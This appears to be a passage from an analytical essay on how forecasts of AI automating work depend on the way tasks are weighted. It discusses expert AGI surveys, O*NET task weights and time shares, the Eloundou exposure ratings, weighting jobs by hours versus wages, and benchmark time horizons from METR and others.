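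This definition mixes several weightings. Physical tasks get a weight of zero. AI has to succeed in *every* desk occupation, so it doesn't matter how many people work in each one or what they earn. Within an occupation, the threshold is 90% of tasks, which seems to refer to the number of tasks, so the remaining 10% could include whatever takes up most of the working day. A footnote to the results gives a looser version, "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which AI could meet while failing completely at some occupations.

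The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance, but their median date was 2047.

Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because one of them leaves a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough, since the two medians may come from different people. Forecasters who count only AI research, such as the AI Futures Project, give much earlier dates.

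The 2026 survey's date is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, even though the newer definition leaves out physical work and allows a 10% shortfall. The later date doesn't necessarily mean experts have become more skeptical, because the 2026 panel includes economists and policy researchers, the system has to beat strong professionals, and a majority of panelists has to agree that it has arrived. Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 slightly raised their ratings of AI's expected impact on society by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

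The condition about agreement is awkward because panelists have to predict each other's opinions as well as AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to an earlier question on similar grounds. Respondents had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, and the institute's report presented those percentages as the scenarios' probabilities. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority will hold a particular opinion.

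The panel's experts also expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, according to the news site AIgazine. This is a share of time, but it measures AI use rather than automation, since a person is still working during an assisted hour. A pilot survey that the AI testing group METR (2025) ran with the institute used outcomes such as unprecedented growth in energy consumption, rather than task shares, as signs that AI had transformed society.

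Experts have often underestimated AI progress on narrower questions that have since been settled. The 2016 respondents gave even odds of AI beating professional testers at all Atari games by 2033, and a system beat the standard human benchmark in 2020. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR's measurement rose from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.1 hours before it closed.

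This is a reason to suspect that the long-range dates are also too late, but not a strong one, because doing well on a benchmark is far from doing 90% of every desk job. Short-term accuracy also hasn't shown which long-term forecasters are better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

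## Weighting the tasks within a job: counts, importance and time

Unlike the expert surveys, studies built on O\*NET start from a written list of tasks, so readers can check which tasks count and how much. Researchers first rate how much AI could help with each task, or have a language model do the rating. They then combine the ratings into one figure for each job. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues complain that papers often don't explain the weights used to combine them. These weights can determine whether a job ranks among the most exposed or somewhere in the middle.

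### What O\*NET records about each task

O\*NET's task ratings come mostly from surveys of people who do the job. Relevance is the percentage of workers who say the task is part of their work. Importance is an average score from 1 to 5. For frequency, workers choose one of seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

The survey asks workers how important a task is for performing the occupation, but doesn't define "important". So a pilot who has never made an emergency landing could reasonably give it the top score.

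O\*NET also labels each rated task as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of workers find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0, and supplemental otherwise. These labels do not measure hours, so a core task might take two minutes a day.

### The Eloundou rubric

The best-known exposure ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). A task has direct exposure and scores 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes at equal quality, meaning the recipient wouldn't notice or care that a language model had helped. In the paper's main measure, a task scores 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software built on top of the model, or the ability to handle images. All other tasks score zero.

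"GPTs are GPTs" combines task scores into a job score by giving each core task a weight of 1 and each supplemental task a weight of 0.5, then scaling the weights to sum to one. The paper also gives an exposure score of 0.5 to tasks that AI could do in half the time only with extra software. This score describes what AI can do, while the weight describes how much the task matters to the job. Suppose a job has three core tasks and two supplemental ones, for a total weight of 4. If a chatbot alone could halve the time for one core task, and extra software could do so for one supplemental task, the job's exposure is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 4, or about 31%.

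Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They set it fairly high because they guessed real savings would be smaller than estimated. When they checked their own labels, a task usually met the threshold if the software could do its core part or nearly all of it.

Both human raters and GPT-4 applied the rubric. The average job had 30% exposure by the human ratings and 34% by GPT-4's. The human figure drops to 14% with no credit for extra software and rises to 46% with full credit.

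The human ratings have two weaknesses that no weighting can fix. The raters knew language models well but mostly didn't work in the occupations they rated. They also labeled many broad activities without knowing which jobs the activities belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier cashing checks at a window and an online merchant emailing confirmations.

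Eloundou and colleagues tested one other weighting by rerunning a set of analyses with O\*NET's importance scores, and found no significant change. They admitted that ignoring relative importance gave some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### One barber, five weightings

The barber is a good test case. Suppose a barber has only four tasks, with these invented figures:

| Task | Type | Importance | Times a day | Minutes each time | Minutes a day |
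|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting hair | Core | 4.8 | 7 | 50 | 350 |
| Sterilizing instruments | Core | 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Taking payments | Core | 4.0 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Keeping records | Supplemental | 2.5 | 1 | 28 | 28 |

If AI could halve the time for payments and records but do nothing for the other two tasks, the barber's exposure would be:

| Weighting | Weight of cutting hair | Exposed share of the job |
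|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 50% |
| Core 1, supplemental 0.5 | 29% | 43% |
| Importance | 30% | 41% |
| Frequency | 32% | 36% |
| Time | 83% | 10% |

Weighting tasks by importance instead of equally makes little difference, because importance scores span a narrow range. Core tasks all score between 3 and 5, so no core task can weigh more than 1.7 times as much as another. This may be why Eloundou and colleagues saw so little change when they weighted tasks by importance. Weights based on hours have no such limit, and the barber here spends 25 times as long cutting hair as taking payments.

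Researchers have tried all of these weightings and several combinations of them. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Acemoglu and Autor in 2011 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues in 2018 weighted tasks by importance. Webb averaged importance, frequency and relevance in 2020, while Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger multiplied frequency by importance in 2026. Bouquet and Sheffi converted frequency into estimated time shares, which Mouchel and colleagues then used in their index. In 2022, Martin and Monahan at the UK's Office for National Statistics multiplied frequency by time weights they assigned themselves.

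Some studies use different weights at different stages. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) splits each task into three to six subtasks and weights those by time, but weights the tasks themselves by relevance. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) used frequency only to drop tasks that people do less than once a month, then counted the remaining tasks equally. They report that workers favored automation for 46.1% of tasks, but those tasks could take up much more or much less than 46.1% of the working day.

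### Estimating how long tasks take

For 876 occupations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the task times that O\*NET lacks, in three steps.

They first converted O\*NET's frequency categories into times per day. "Hourly or more" became seven times a day, "several times daily" became two, and "daily" became one. For rarer tasks they used a fraction based on the hours and weeks worked in the occupation. They then averaged over all surveyed workers, counting a task as "never" for workers who said it wasn't part of their job.

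Next they needed to know how long each task takes. They first asked a language model for durations directly, but the answers, combined with O\*NET's frequencies, added up to more hours than people work. So they gave GPT-5.2 the easier problem of judging which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They told it to ignore how often people do the task and to assume that they have no help from generative AI. For work that takes many sessions, such as writing a book, "once" meant a day's meaningful progress. The researchers discarded ties, "can't tell" answers and answers to which the model gave a probability below 70%. They then ranked each job's tasks by their wins and losses in the remaining comparisons.

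The last step was a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. If a worker does task *i* *fᵢ* times a day and takes *dᵢ* hours each time, the durations have to satisfy:

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ = 7

The total is seven hours rather than eight, to leave room for breaks and for work that O\*NET doesn't list. The durations must also follow the ranking, with each task longer than the next by at least a small fixed margin. Many sets of durations can meet these conditions, so the program picks the one with the largest difference between the longest task and the shortest. A task's time share is *fᵢdᵢ*/7.

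The program would assign any spare time to the top-ranked task, because that widens the difference most. This could exaggerate the difference, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a second version that made the time shares as even as possible within the same constraints. The exposure results hardly changed.

### How far to trust the time shares

For 64% of occupations, the program couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once. The margin causes this, because each step up the ranking must add time, and a job with many frequent tasks runs out of hours. Without the margin, giving every task the same duration would always work. The researchers dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until a solution existed, so for most jobs the model's ranking doesn't fully determine the order of the estimated durations.

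The remaining constraints still allowed more than one solution, so the researchers searched for the one furthest from the published solution in each occupation. The distance averaged 1.5 hours, about what results from moving one hour of the day from one task to another. The largest distance was 6.05 hours, so the constraints do little to determine the solution for that occupation.

The researchers also compared the program's ranking with workers' judgments. They recruited human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives, and kept 10 or 11 from each group after quality checks. These workers compared pairs of their own tasks, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking per occupation. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with the program's ranking ranged from 0.50 for customer service representatives to 0.66 for human resources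 managers. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about 75% to 83% of task pairs in the same order. The correlation was statistically significant in every group except customer service. Individual workers agreed with their own group's ranking about as closely as the program's ranking did, with average correlations of 0.46 to 0.67.

That result is decent support for the ranking, but it doesn't test the estimated hours. Two people can agree that a haircut takes longer than a phone call but disagree about whether it takes twice as long or twenty times as long. All five occupations are mainly desk jobs, so the result doesn't support the estimates for massage therapists and forest workers.

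The frequencies were only spot-checked. Some looked sensible, such as dental hygienists cleaning deposits from teeth about six times a day and running a community health clinic about once in a thousand days. But counting "hourly or more" as seven times a day is a serious problem for jobs with many short, repeated tasks. A customer service representative who takes 60 calls a day is credited with seven at most. Because each call is also short, the task will rank low and be assigned little time. This probably understates the time that call handlers and clerks spend on routine transactions, which are among the tasks most exposed to AI.

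### What time weights change

Massage therapists and economists have the same exposure by the Eloundou weights, but time weights move them in opposite directions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' estimates, which use an updated version of the 2023 rubric, include these occupations:

| Occupation | Core 1, supplemental 0.5 | Time share |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
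| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Forest workers spend most of their time on tasks such as cutting trees and driving bulldozers. AI could help them keep a tally of the trees they have examined, but that takes hardly any of the day. Actuaries have many tasks that AI can't speed up much, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but they do these rarely and spend most of their hours analyzing statistics and calculating premiums.

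Weighting by time lowers exposure for most jobs, as it does for the forest workers, because exposed tasks tend to be short. But it raises exposure for the jobs that were already the most exposed. If AI takes over tasks in roughly the order of today's exposure ratings, a forecast for the typical job should therefore give a later date with time weights than with the Eloundou weights.

The change also alters the list of most exposed jobs that newspapers and government reports often quote. Eleven of the top 25 drop out, including nine clerical or customer service jobs. Their replacements include actuaries, statisticians, economists and poets. The 25 least exposed jobs stay the same.

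The large increases for analytical jobs are better evidence that weights matter than the disappearance of the clerks. Four of the 11 jobs that left the list, including bookkeeping clerks, have higher exposure than before when tasks are weighted by time, but they fell out because the analytical jobs rose more. Customer service representatives lost only five points, and the cap on frequencies could explain some of that drop.

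If these time shares are roughly right, O\*NET's own fields are poor substitutes for them. The average core task takes 0.38 hours a day and the average supplemental task 0.25, so giving core tasks double weight isn't far off on average, but the distinction explains only 1.3% of the variation in time between tasks. Importance is a better guide, with a significant rank correlation with time in 504 of the 876 occupations. Frequency alone is the worst guide, with a significant correlation in only 131 occupations. The average correlation in those 131 is negative, so the tasks people do most often in them tend to take up less of the day.

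### Asking a language model directly

Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used a much simpler method in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, a study for Anthropic. They asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what fraction of their time workers in each occupation spend on each task. By Claude's estimate, writing and maintaining code takes up 23% of a programmer's time and analyzing or rewriting programs another 15%, while testing, documentation and meetings each take less.

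These numbers look plausible, but it's hard to know where they come from. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on a related skill, estimating how long a single piece of work takes. On 1,000 software tasks, Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. A model could do well on this test and still be wrong about how a programmer's week divides up, and Tamkin and McCrory describe their time allocations as "only approximate".

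The two sets of time shares agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across the 16,510 tasks that appear in both. This slightly overstates their agreement, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their 70% cutoff partly to maximize agreement with Tamkin and McCrory's data. In a regression, Tamkin and McCrory's shares explain only 24% of the variation in those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

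Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from the slope of that regression that their shares are more even than Tamkin and McCrory's. This looks like a mistake, because a weak correlation also flattens the slope. Once the correlation is taken into account, their published figures imply that their shares vary about one and a half times as much as Tamkin and McCrory's. Uneven shares push a job's exposure toward the extremes, so an actuary's 89% might well be lower with Claude's shares.

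The best outside test of the direct approach comes from Freund and Mann's *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025). They had a language model write time diaries for broad groups of occupations, dividing the day among 38 clusters of O\*NET tasks. To check the method, they repeated it with the 17 activities in a 2012 survey of how German workers spent their time. The correlation between the model's time shares and the workers' averaged 0.54 across occupations but varied a lot. It was lowest for some clerical groups, where many workers reported "programming", perhaps because the German wording could also mean using a computer.

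So language models have some ability to estimate how people spend their working days. But dividing a day among 17 broad activities is much easier than dividing it among the 20 or so specific tasks of one job. Nobody has yet compared either set of O\*NET time shares with recorded hours across many occupations.

### Why exposure doesn't give a date

Even perfect time shares would supply only the weights in a forecast. Eloundou and colleagues say they do not predict when the technology will develop or be adopted. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) says their scores combine the abilities of a 2023 model with an American list of separate tasks, and argues that these limitations compound each other. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* gets closer to a forecast by rating tasks at four stages of AI capability. The ratings give an order in which tasks become exposed, but a forecaster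 still has to estimate when each future stage will arrive.

Since an exposed task can still take half its original time, an actuary with 89% exposure might save only 44.5% of the day.

The weights change once people use AI. In Anthropic's example, a home inspector who writes reports faster still has to travel to the house, so inspections become a larger part of the job. Mann has noticed something similar in economics. In *How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026), he says he now spends much less time writing code and much more time checking it. In Freund and Mann's model, when AI takes over a task, the time workers spend on all their other tasks grows in proportion.

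The actuary's unexposed tasks start at 11% of the day. If AI halves the time for everything else and the actuary does the same mix of work as before, they grow to 20%. If it cuts that time by 80%, they grow to 38%. The shift could be smaller, or go the other way, if cheaper analysis leads clients to ask for much more of it.

Time-weighted forecasts need base-year weights from before AI took over much of the work. If time shares were measured again every year, a task that AI had completely taken over would use no human time, so its weight would fall to zero and it would never count toward the automated share. The instruction to GPT-5.2 to assume no help from AI fits this use, and METR (2026) notes that Tamkin and McCrory's productivity estimate also relies on the mix of tasks from before AI.

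## Adding up across jobs: workers, hours and wages

An exposure figure for each job isn't yet a figure for the economy. There are far more cashiers than actuaries, and actuaries earn far more than cashiers, so a forecaster has to decide how much each job counts. A task's weight in the whole economy is then a product:

weight of a task = the job's share of the economy × the task's share of the job

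The job's share can be its share of all workers, all hours or all wages. Workers and hours give different answers only because some jobs have more part-timers or longer weeks. Hours and wages can differ much more, and by an amount that is easy to work out:

exposed share of wages ÷ exposed share of hours = average hourly pay for exposed work ÷ average hourly pay for all work

If exposed work fills 40% of hours and pays 20% above the average wage, it accounts for 48% of wages. If it pays the average wage, its share is 40% whether weighted by hours or by wages, however unequal wages are.

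### Exposed work by hours and by pay

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, did this sum for the US. They started from O\*NET's frequency survey for 12,495 tasks and converted each answer into a yearly count, from 1 for the rarest category to 260 for "daily" and 2,080 for "hourly or more". Workers who never do a task counted as zero. A task's share of its job is its yearly count divided by the total for all the job's tasks. Farm labor contractors, for example, do their tasks about 1,960 times a year in total, and about 471 of those are supervising workers, so supervision counts as 24% of the job.

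This treats every instance of every task in a job as equally long, which is a big assumption.

After removing unreliable estimates and matching O\*NET jobs to Census occupations, Bouquet and Sheffi had about 8,500 tasks in 290 occupations. They took hours and earnings from a large 2024 household survey. "Employment" in their results means full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. They split each job's pay among its tasks in the same proportions as they split its labor.

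For exposure they used the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The last column here divides the published wage totals by the labor totals:

| Tasks | Share of labor | Share of wages | Pay per full-time year (1999 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to a chatbot alone | 15.0% | 15.1% | $37,700 |
| Exposed with extra software | 42.0% | 51.2% | $45,700 |
| Not exposed | 42.9% | 33.6% | $29,400 |

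(The paper's abstract gives 52% rather than 51.2%, and its introduction puts unexposed work at about 45% of labor. The table follows the detailed results.)

The whole difference between the two weightings comes from the software group. Work that a chatbot alone could speed up is mostly routine office work and pays about the average, so its share is nearly the same under both weightings. Work in the software group is mostly non-routine analysis and dealing with people, which pays well. Nearly two thirds of the unexposed labor is manual.

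Counting tasks equally appears to give about the same national total as weighting them by labor, even though work is concentrated in a small share of tasks. The top 1% of tasks, about 85 of them, account for 18% of all labor and 23% of all wages, and the top tenth account for 61% of labor. Mouchel and colleagues report that 13.5% of tasks fall in the chatbot group under the 2023 ratings, and 41.4% in the group that needs software or image abilities. The labor shares are close to these, at 15% and 42%. The samples differ a little, but the large errors from counting tasks equally in individual jobs seem to mostly cancel out in the national total. Weighting by wages does change the total, because exposure and pay tend to rise together.

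### When tasks don't last equally long

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the equal-duration assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. With non-routine tasks twice as long, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. With non-routine tasks five times as long, they explained 56%. They defend the assumption by arguing that durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten, while frequencies range from 1 to 2,080 a year.

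That comparison overstates how much frequency matters. Tasks that people do once a year barely affect the total either way. Most of the weight falls on tasks that people do between once a day and once an hour, only an eightfold range, so duration could easily matter as much as frequency.

The published totals allow an estimate of how the headline figures would change if non-routine tasks took longer. Doubling the labor and wages for every non-routine task, then rescaling to 100%, raises the software group from 42% to 44% of labor and from 51% to 54% of wages. Multiplying by five instead raises it to 46% and 56%. The chatbot group falls from 15% of labor to 12% with doubling and to 10% with multiplying by five. The estimate is crude because it lets jobs full of non-routine work grow, when each job's total hours should stay fixed. Still, the software group's share of wages stays nine or ten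 points above its share of labor. This makes sense because the gap comes from pay differences between jobs, and a wrong duration only moves time around within a job.

Assuming equal durations is more worrying for jobs whose exposed tasks are systematically shorter or longer than the rest. It makes a barber look far too exposed and could make an actuary look less exposed than they are. If the time estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are right, the assumption probably overstates exposure in many low-paid manual jobs and understates it in well-paid analytical ones. The true gap between hours and wages would then be wider than ten points. A proper check would apply those time estimates to the same wage data.

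As one outside check, Bouquet and Sheffi find that their shares help to predict pay. Pay is about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated a job is on a few tasks, while O\*NET's importance scores give the opposite relationship. This suggests that the frequencies contain information that importance scores lack, but it is far from enough to show that they measure hours.

The sample covers 65% of US labor but only 61% of labor costs, so the missing jobs pay about a fifth more on average than the included ones. If they are as exposed as other well-paid jobs, the national totals should be higher than the sample's, especially when jobs are weighted by wages.

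### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

The 42% and 51% count every task in the software group in full. Eloundou and colleagues gave such tasks half credit in their main measure, and a stricter forecaster could give them none. Applying each choice to the shares above gives the following totals:

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | Exposed share of labor | Exposed share of wages | Gap |
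|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.1% | 0.1 points |
| Half | 36.0% | 40.7% | 4.7 points |
| Full | 57.0% | 66.3% | 9.3 points |

Giving full credit for unbuilt software, rather than none, adds 42 percentage points to the exposed share of labor. Weighting by wages instead of labor never adds more than about nine points, and adds practically nothing when unbuilt software gets no credit. People who disagree about whether to weight by hours or wages could be missing a much larger disagreement about how much to count unbuilt software.

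Mouchel and colleagues examined this choice directly. They had seven open-weight language models (models anyone can download) rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks for a hypothetical 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. They also gave the models relevant news and research passages and survey data on working conditions. They then combined the seven sets of ratings to fit records of Claude use and added up the tasks with Bouquet and Sheffi's shares, so their results also rely on the equal-duration assumption.

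Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 2023 ratings did. But they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the group that needs extra software or image abilities, compared with 41% in 2023. Which index shows more exposure therefore depends on how much credit the tasks in that group get. With no credit, 8.6 million workers are in jobs that score above 0.5 on the new index, compared with 5.5 million on the old one. With full credit, the new index gives 45.0 million and the old one 74.1 million. The order flips somewhere between a quarter and half credit, so the same ratings can be used to claim that AI exposure is either higher or lower than previously thought.

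Counts of workers above a cutoff exaggerate the effect, so average exposure across workers is a fairer test. As the credit goes from none to full, average exposure rises from 15% to 56% on the 2023 ratings and from 17% to 34% on the new index. Mouchel and colleagues also give average exposure for each fifth of workers by pay. If we assume a typical wage for each fifth, weighting by wages instead of workers would add only five or six percentage points on either index at half credit. Going from no credit to full credit therefore changes average exposure roughly three to eight times as much as switching the weights does.

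Mouchel and colleagues call the credit a choice that no data can settle. That seems right for an index of who is exposed today, but half credit is a strange compromise in a dated forecast, because the software will either exist in 2028 or it won't. A forecaster can instead give the task a later date, which can be checked against what happens.

Fitting the ratings to Claude use also affects the comparison between weighting by workers and weighting by wages. The fit gave about half the weight to the most conservative of the seven models, which lowered average exposure by a third for the lowest-paid fifth of workers but by only 15% for the highest-paid fifth. Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers, so low scores for manual jobs partly reflect who uses Claude. Because the fit already favors well-paid work, weighting such an index by wages favors it a second time.

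### Other estimates, and how well they agree

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a 2025 brief from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon estimates that 42% of US jobs and 40% of US labor income are exposed to AI. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how weighting by wages affects exposure. A job counts in full toward the 42% if AI could do at least half its activities. In the 40%, each job counts by its earnings and by the percentage of it that AI could do, so a job that is 70% exposed contributes 70% of its pay.

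In the brief, exposure rises with pay until around the 80th to 90th percentile, where AI could do about half the work, and then falls sharply for the highest earners, such as executives and medical specialists. Weighting by wages gives those earners a lot of influence, so their lower exposure limits how much the weighting can raise the total.

Arnon used a separate set of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which put tasks into bands by how much of each task AI could do. Interpreting the bands differently changes the share of income from 40% to 38% or 48%. The economist Daron Acemoglu got 20% from the same ratings for his productivity estimate, partly because he left out tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. Here too, the scoring of partly automatable tasks matters more than a typical change in weights.

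Forecasters may disagree about which jobs will be automated first. Epoch AI compared older measures of how automatable each occupation is, built from sources such as patents, AI benchmarks and crowdsourced ratings. Among the measures that focused on AI, the two most closely correlated shared only 8% of their variation, and the others were uncorrelated. A forecaster using measures like these could choose the right weights and still be wrong about which jobs are automated first.

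Most of the AI-focused measures rated managers and professionals as more automatable than measures of pre-AI automation had. This matters because weighting by wages raises the automated share when a technology does well-paid work first, but lowers it when the technology starts with badly paid work.

The works that Epoch AI reviewed end in 2023, and newer indexes agree more closely. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used language models to score tasks on features such as the amount of available training data, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 ratings. Each index explains about half the variation in the other. Some of that agreement may come from the shared method, since language models read the same O\*NET tasks for both. Schaal also found that exposure mostly rises with pay but has no clear relationship with how many people do a job, which fits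 the pattern in the national totals.

Models that rank jobs similarly can still disagree about how exposed those jobs are to AI. IZA World of Labor's *Workers Deserve More Honest Estimates of AI Job Risk* describes an experiment in which four leading models rated the same task descriptions. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across the models, a much larger difference than any that comes from choosing between hours and wages.

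### From ten points to years

The gap could shift a forecast date by however long the labor share would take to rise from 42% to 52%, the same tasks' current share of wages. This is only an illustration, because it treats exposed work as if it were automated.

At nine points a year, about the pace Mertens and colleagues measured for text-based tasks, the delay is 13 months.

Arnon's projections are much slower. Arnon assumes that only 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating, which shrinks the ten-point gap to 2.3 points. Arnon also projects that the affected share of the economy will grow from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, or about a quarter of a point a year. At that rate the delay is about nine years.

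Both calculations assume steady progress, so the actual delay could be longer if progress stalls at physical work. By Bouquet and Sheffi's classification, cognitive tasks of all kinds make up 71% of labor and 80% of wages in their sample. AI that could do all of these tasks but no manual work would pass a 75% threshold if tasks were weighted by wages, but not if they were weighted by hours. The delay would then depend on how long it takes to automate some of the manual work, and neither of these rates can be used to estimate that.

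## Tests of AI systems and records of their use

Exposure ratings are guesses about what software could do. Tests measure how well AI systems do the work, and usage records show what people already ask AI to do, so both give better evidence about the *a* terms than ratings can. But both also weight tasks, because test designers choose which tasks to include and users choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot.

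The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. On one set of tasks, language models released between 2023 and 2025 would on average succeed half the time at work that takes a person about 100 hours. On another set, OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had the same success rate only on tasks that take a person about 110 minutes.

### Thousands of text tasks

The 100-hour figure follows from the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to their worker evaluations. They started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and had GPT-4 judge which ones a language model could speed up by at least 10%. That left 11,768 tasks, or 63%. They dropped another 232 for lack of workable examples, and their results so far cover 6,648 of the remaining 11,536.

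GPT-5 then wrote short examples of each task, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Five models answered each example in at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across the five models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

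Each rated answer counts the same in these averages, so this is roughly a count weight. Science jobs supply 3,750 of the ratings and food preparation and serving jobs only 1,275, although far more people work in food. Counting each of the 22 job families equally would raise the success rate only from 60% to 62%. Weighting each example by the hours it takes would lower it to about 54%, assuming the durations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That drop equals less than a year of progress at the pace the study measured.

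The weights have so little effect here partly because success barely depends on task length. When a task takes ten times as long, the success rate is only about 6.6 percentage points lower. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which AI gets better at short and long tasks together. They contrast it with "crashing waves", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding.

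GPT-4's screening matters far more, because it gives 37% of O\*NET's tasks a weight of zero. If AI can't do any of those, a 60% success rate on the rest amounts to about 38% of the whole list. The projected success rate for 2030 falls from between 88% and 97% to between 55% and 61%, and even perfect scores on the remaining tasks would give only 63%. Extending the study's trend therefore can't show when AI will reach 90% of O\*NET tasks, the threshold in the 2019 expert survey.

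The projection has been fairly stable. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), the April 2026 version projected that most tasks would reach 80% to 95% by 2029. Another year at the measured pace would raise that range to about 86% to 97%, close to the newer figures for 2030. Both projections assume that AI keeps improving as fast as it has recently, which Mertens and colleagues consider an upper bound.

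The 100-hour figure deserves more suspicion. It lies near the upper end of the durations in the data, and the raters estimated those durations themselves. Little work that takes two and a half weeks fits into 700 words, and the examples leave out anything that requires opening files or going back and forth with a colleague. The curve is also so flat that a small change in the required success rate greatly changes the task length. At 80% success, even the best models in the study could handle only tasks of up to about five minutes.

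### How METR fits a time horizon

The 110 minutes is a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted this curve for each model:

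p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *h* and *β* come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

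The horizon is given in hours, but it uses a task's length as a measure of difficulty, not as a weight. An eight-hour task gets no more weight than a three-second one. In the later 228-task version of the suite, 66 tasks take a person about 30 seconds or less.

Better results on easy tasks can also shorten a model's estimated time horizon. For METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

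The fit gives less weight to similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues grouped tasks into families, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task on its own, rather than 16 times as much. This reduces the extra influence a task gains when a list splits it into many similar ones.

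### Why software dominates

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues chose these fields to measure the skills behind research and software engineering, partly because an AI system with those skills could be dangerous. They also chose them for convenience, because a program can check code automatically. But automatic scoring excludes most work that depends on judgment. The original tasks also involve no other people, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize a single mistake.

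METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The forecast date for a one-month horizon in software therefore cannot be applied to law or management, even if the trends have the same slope.

The horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from METR's own code to both its maintainers and outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the AI results fitted their times better. At that ratio, a two-hour horizon might correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the code, though so few issues provide very weak evidence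 for the exact ratio.

### Changing the list changes the trend

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is close to a natural experiment in task weighting. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR also changed its testing software and measured fewer models, but it attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and random noise.

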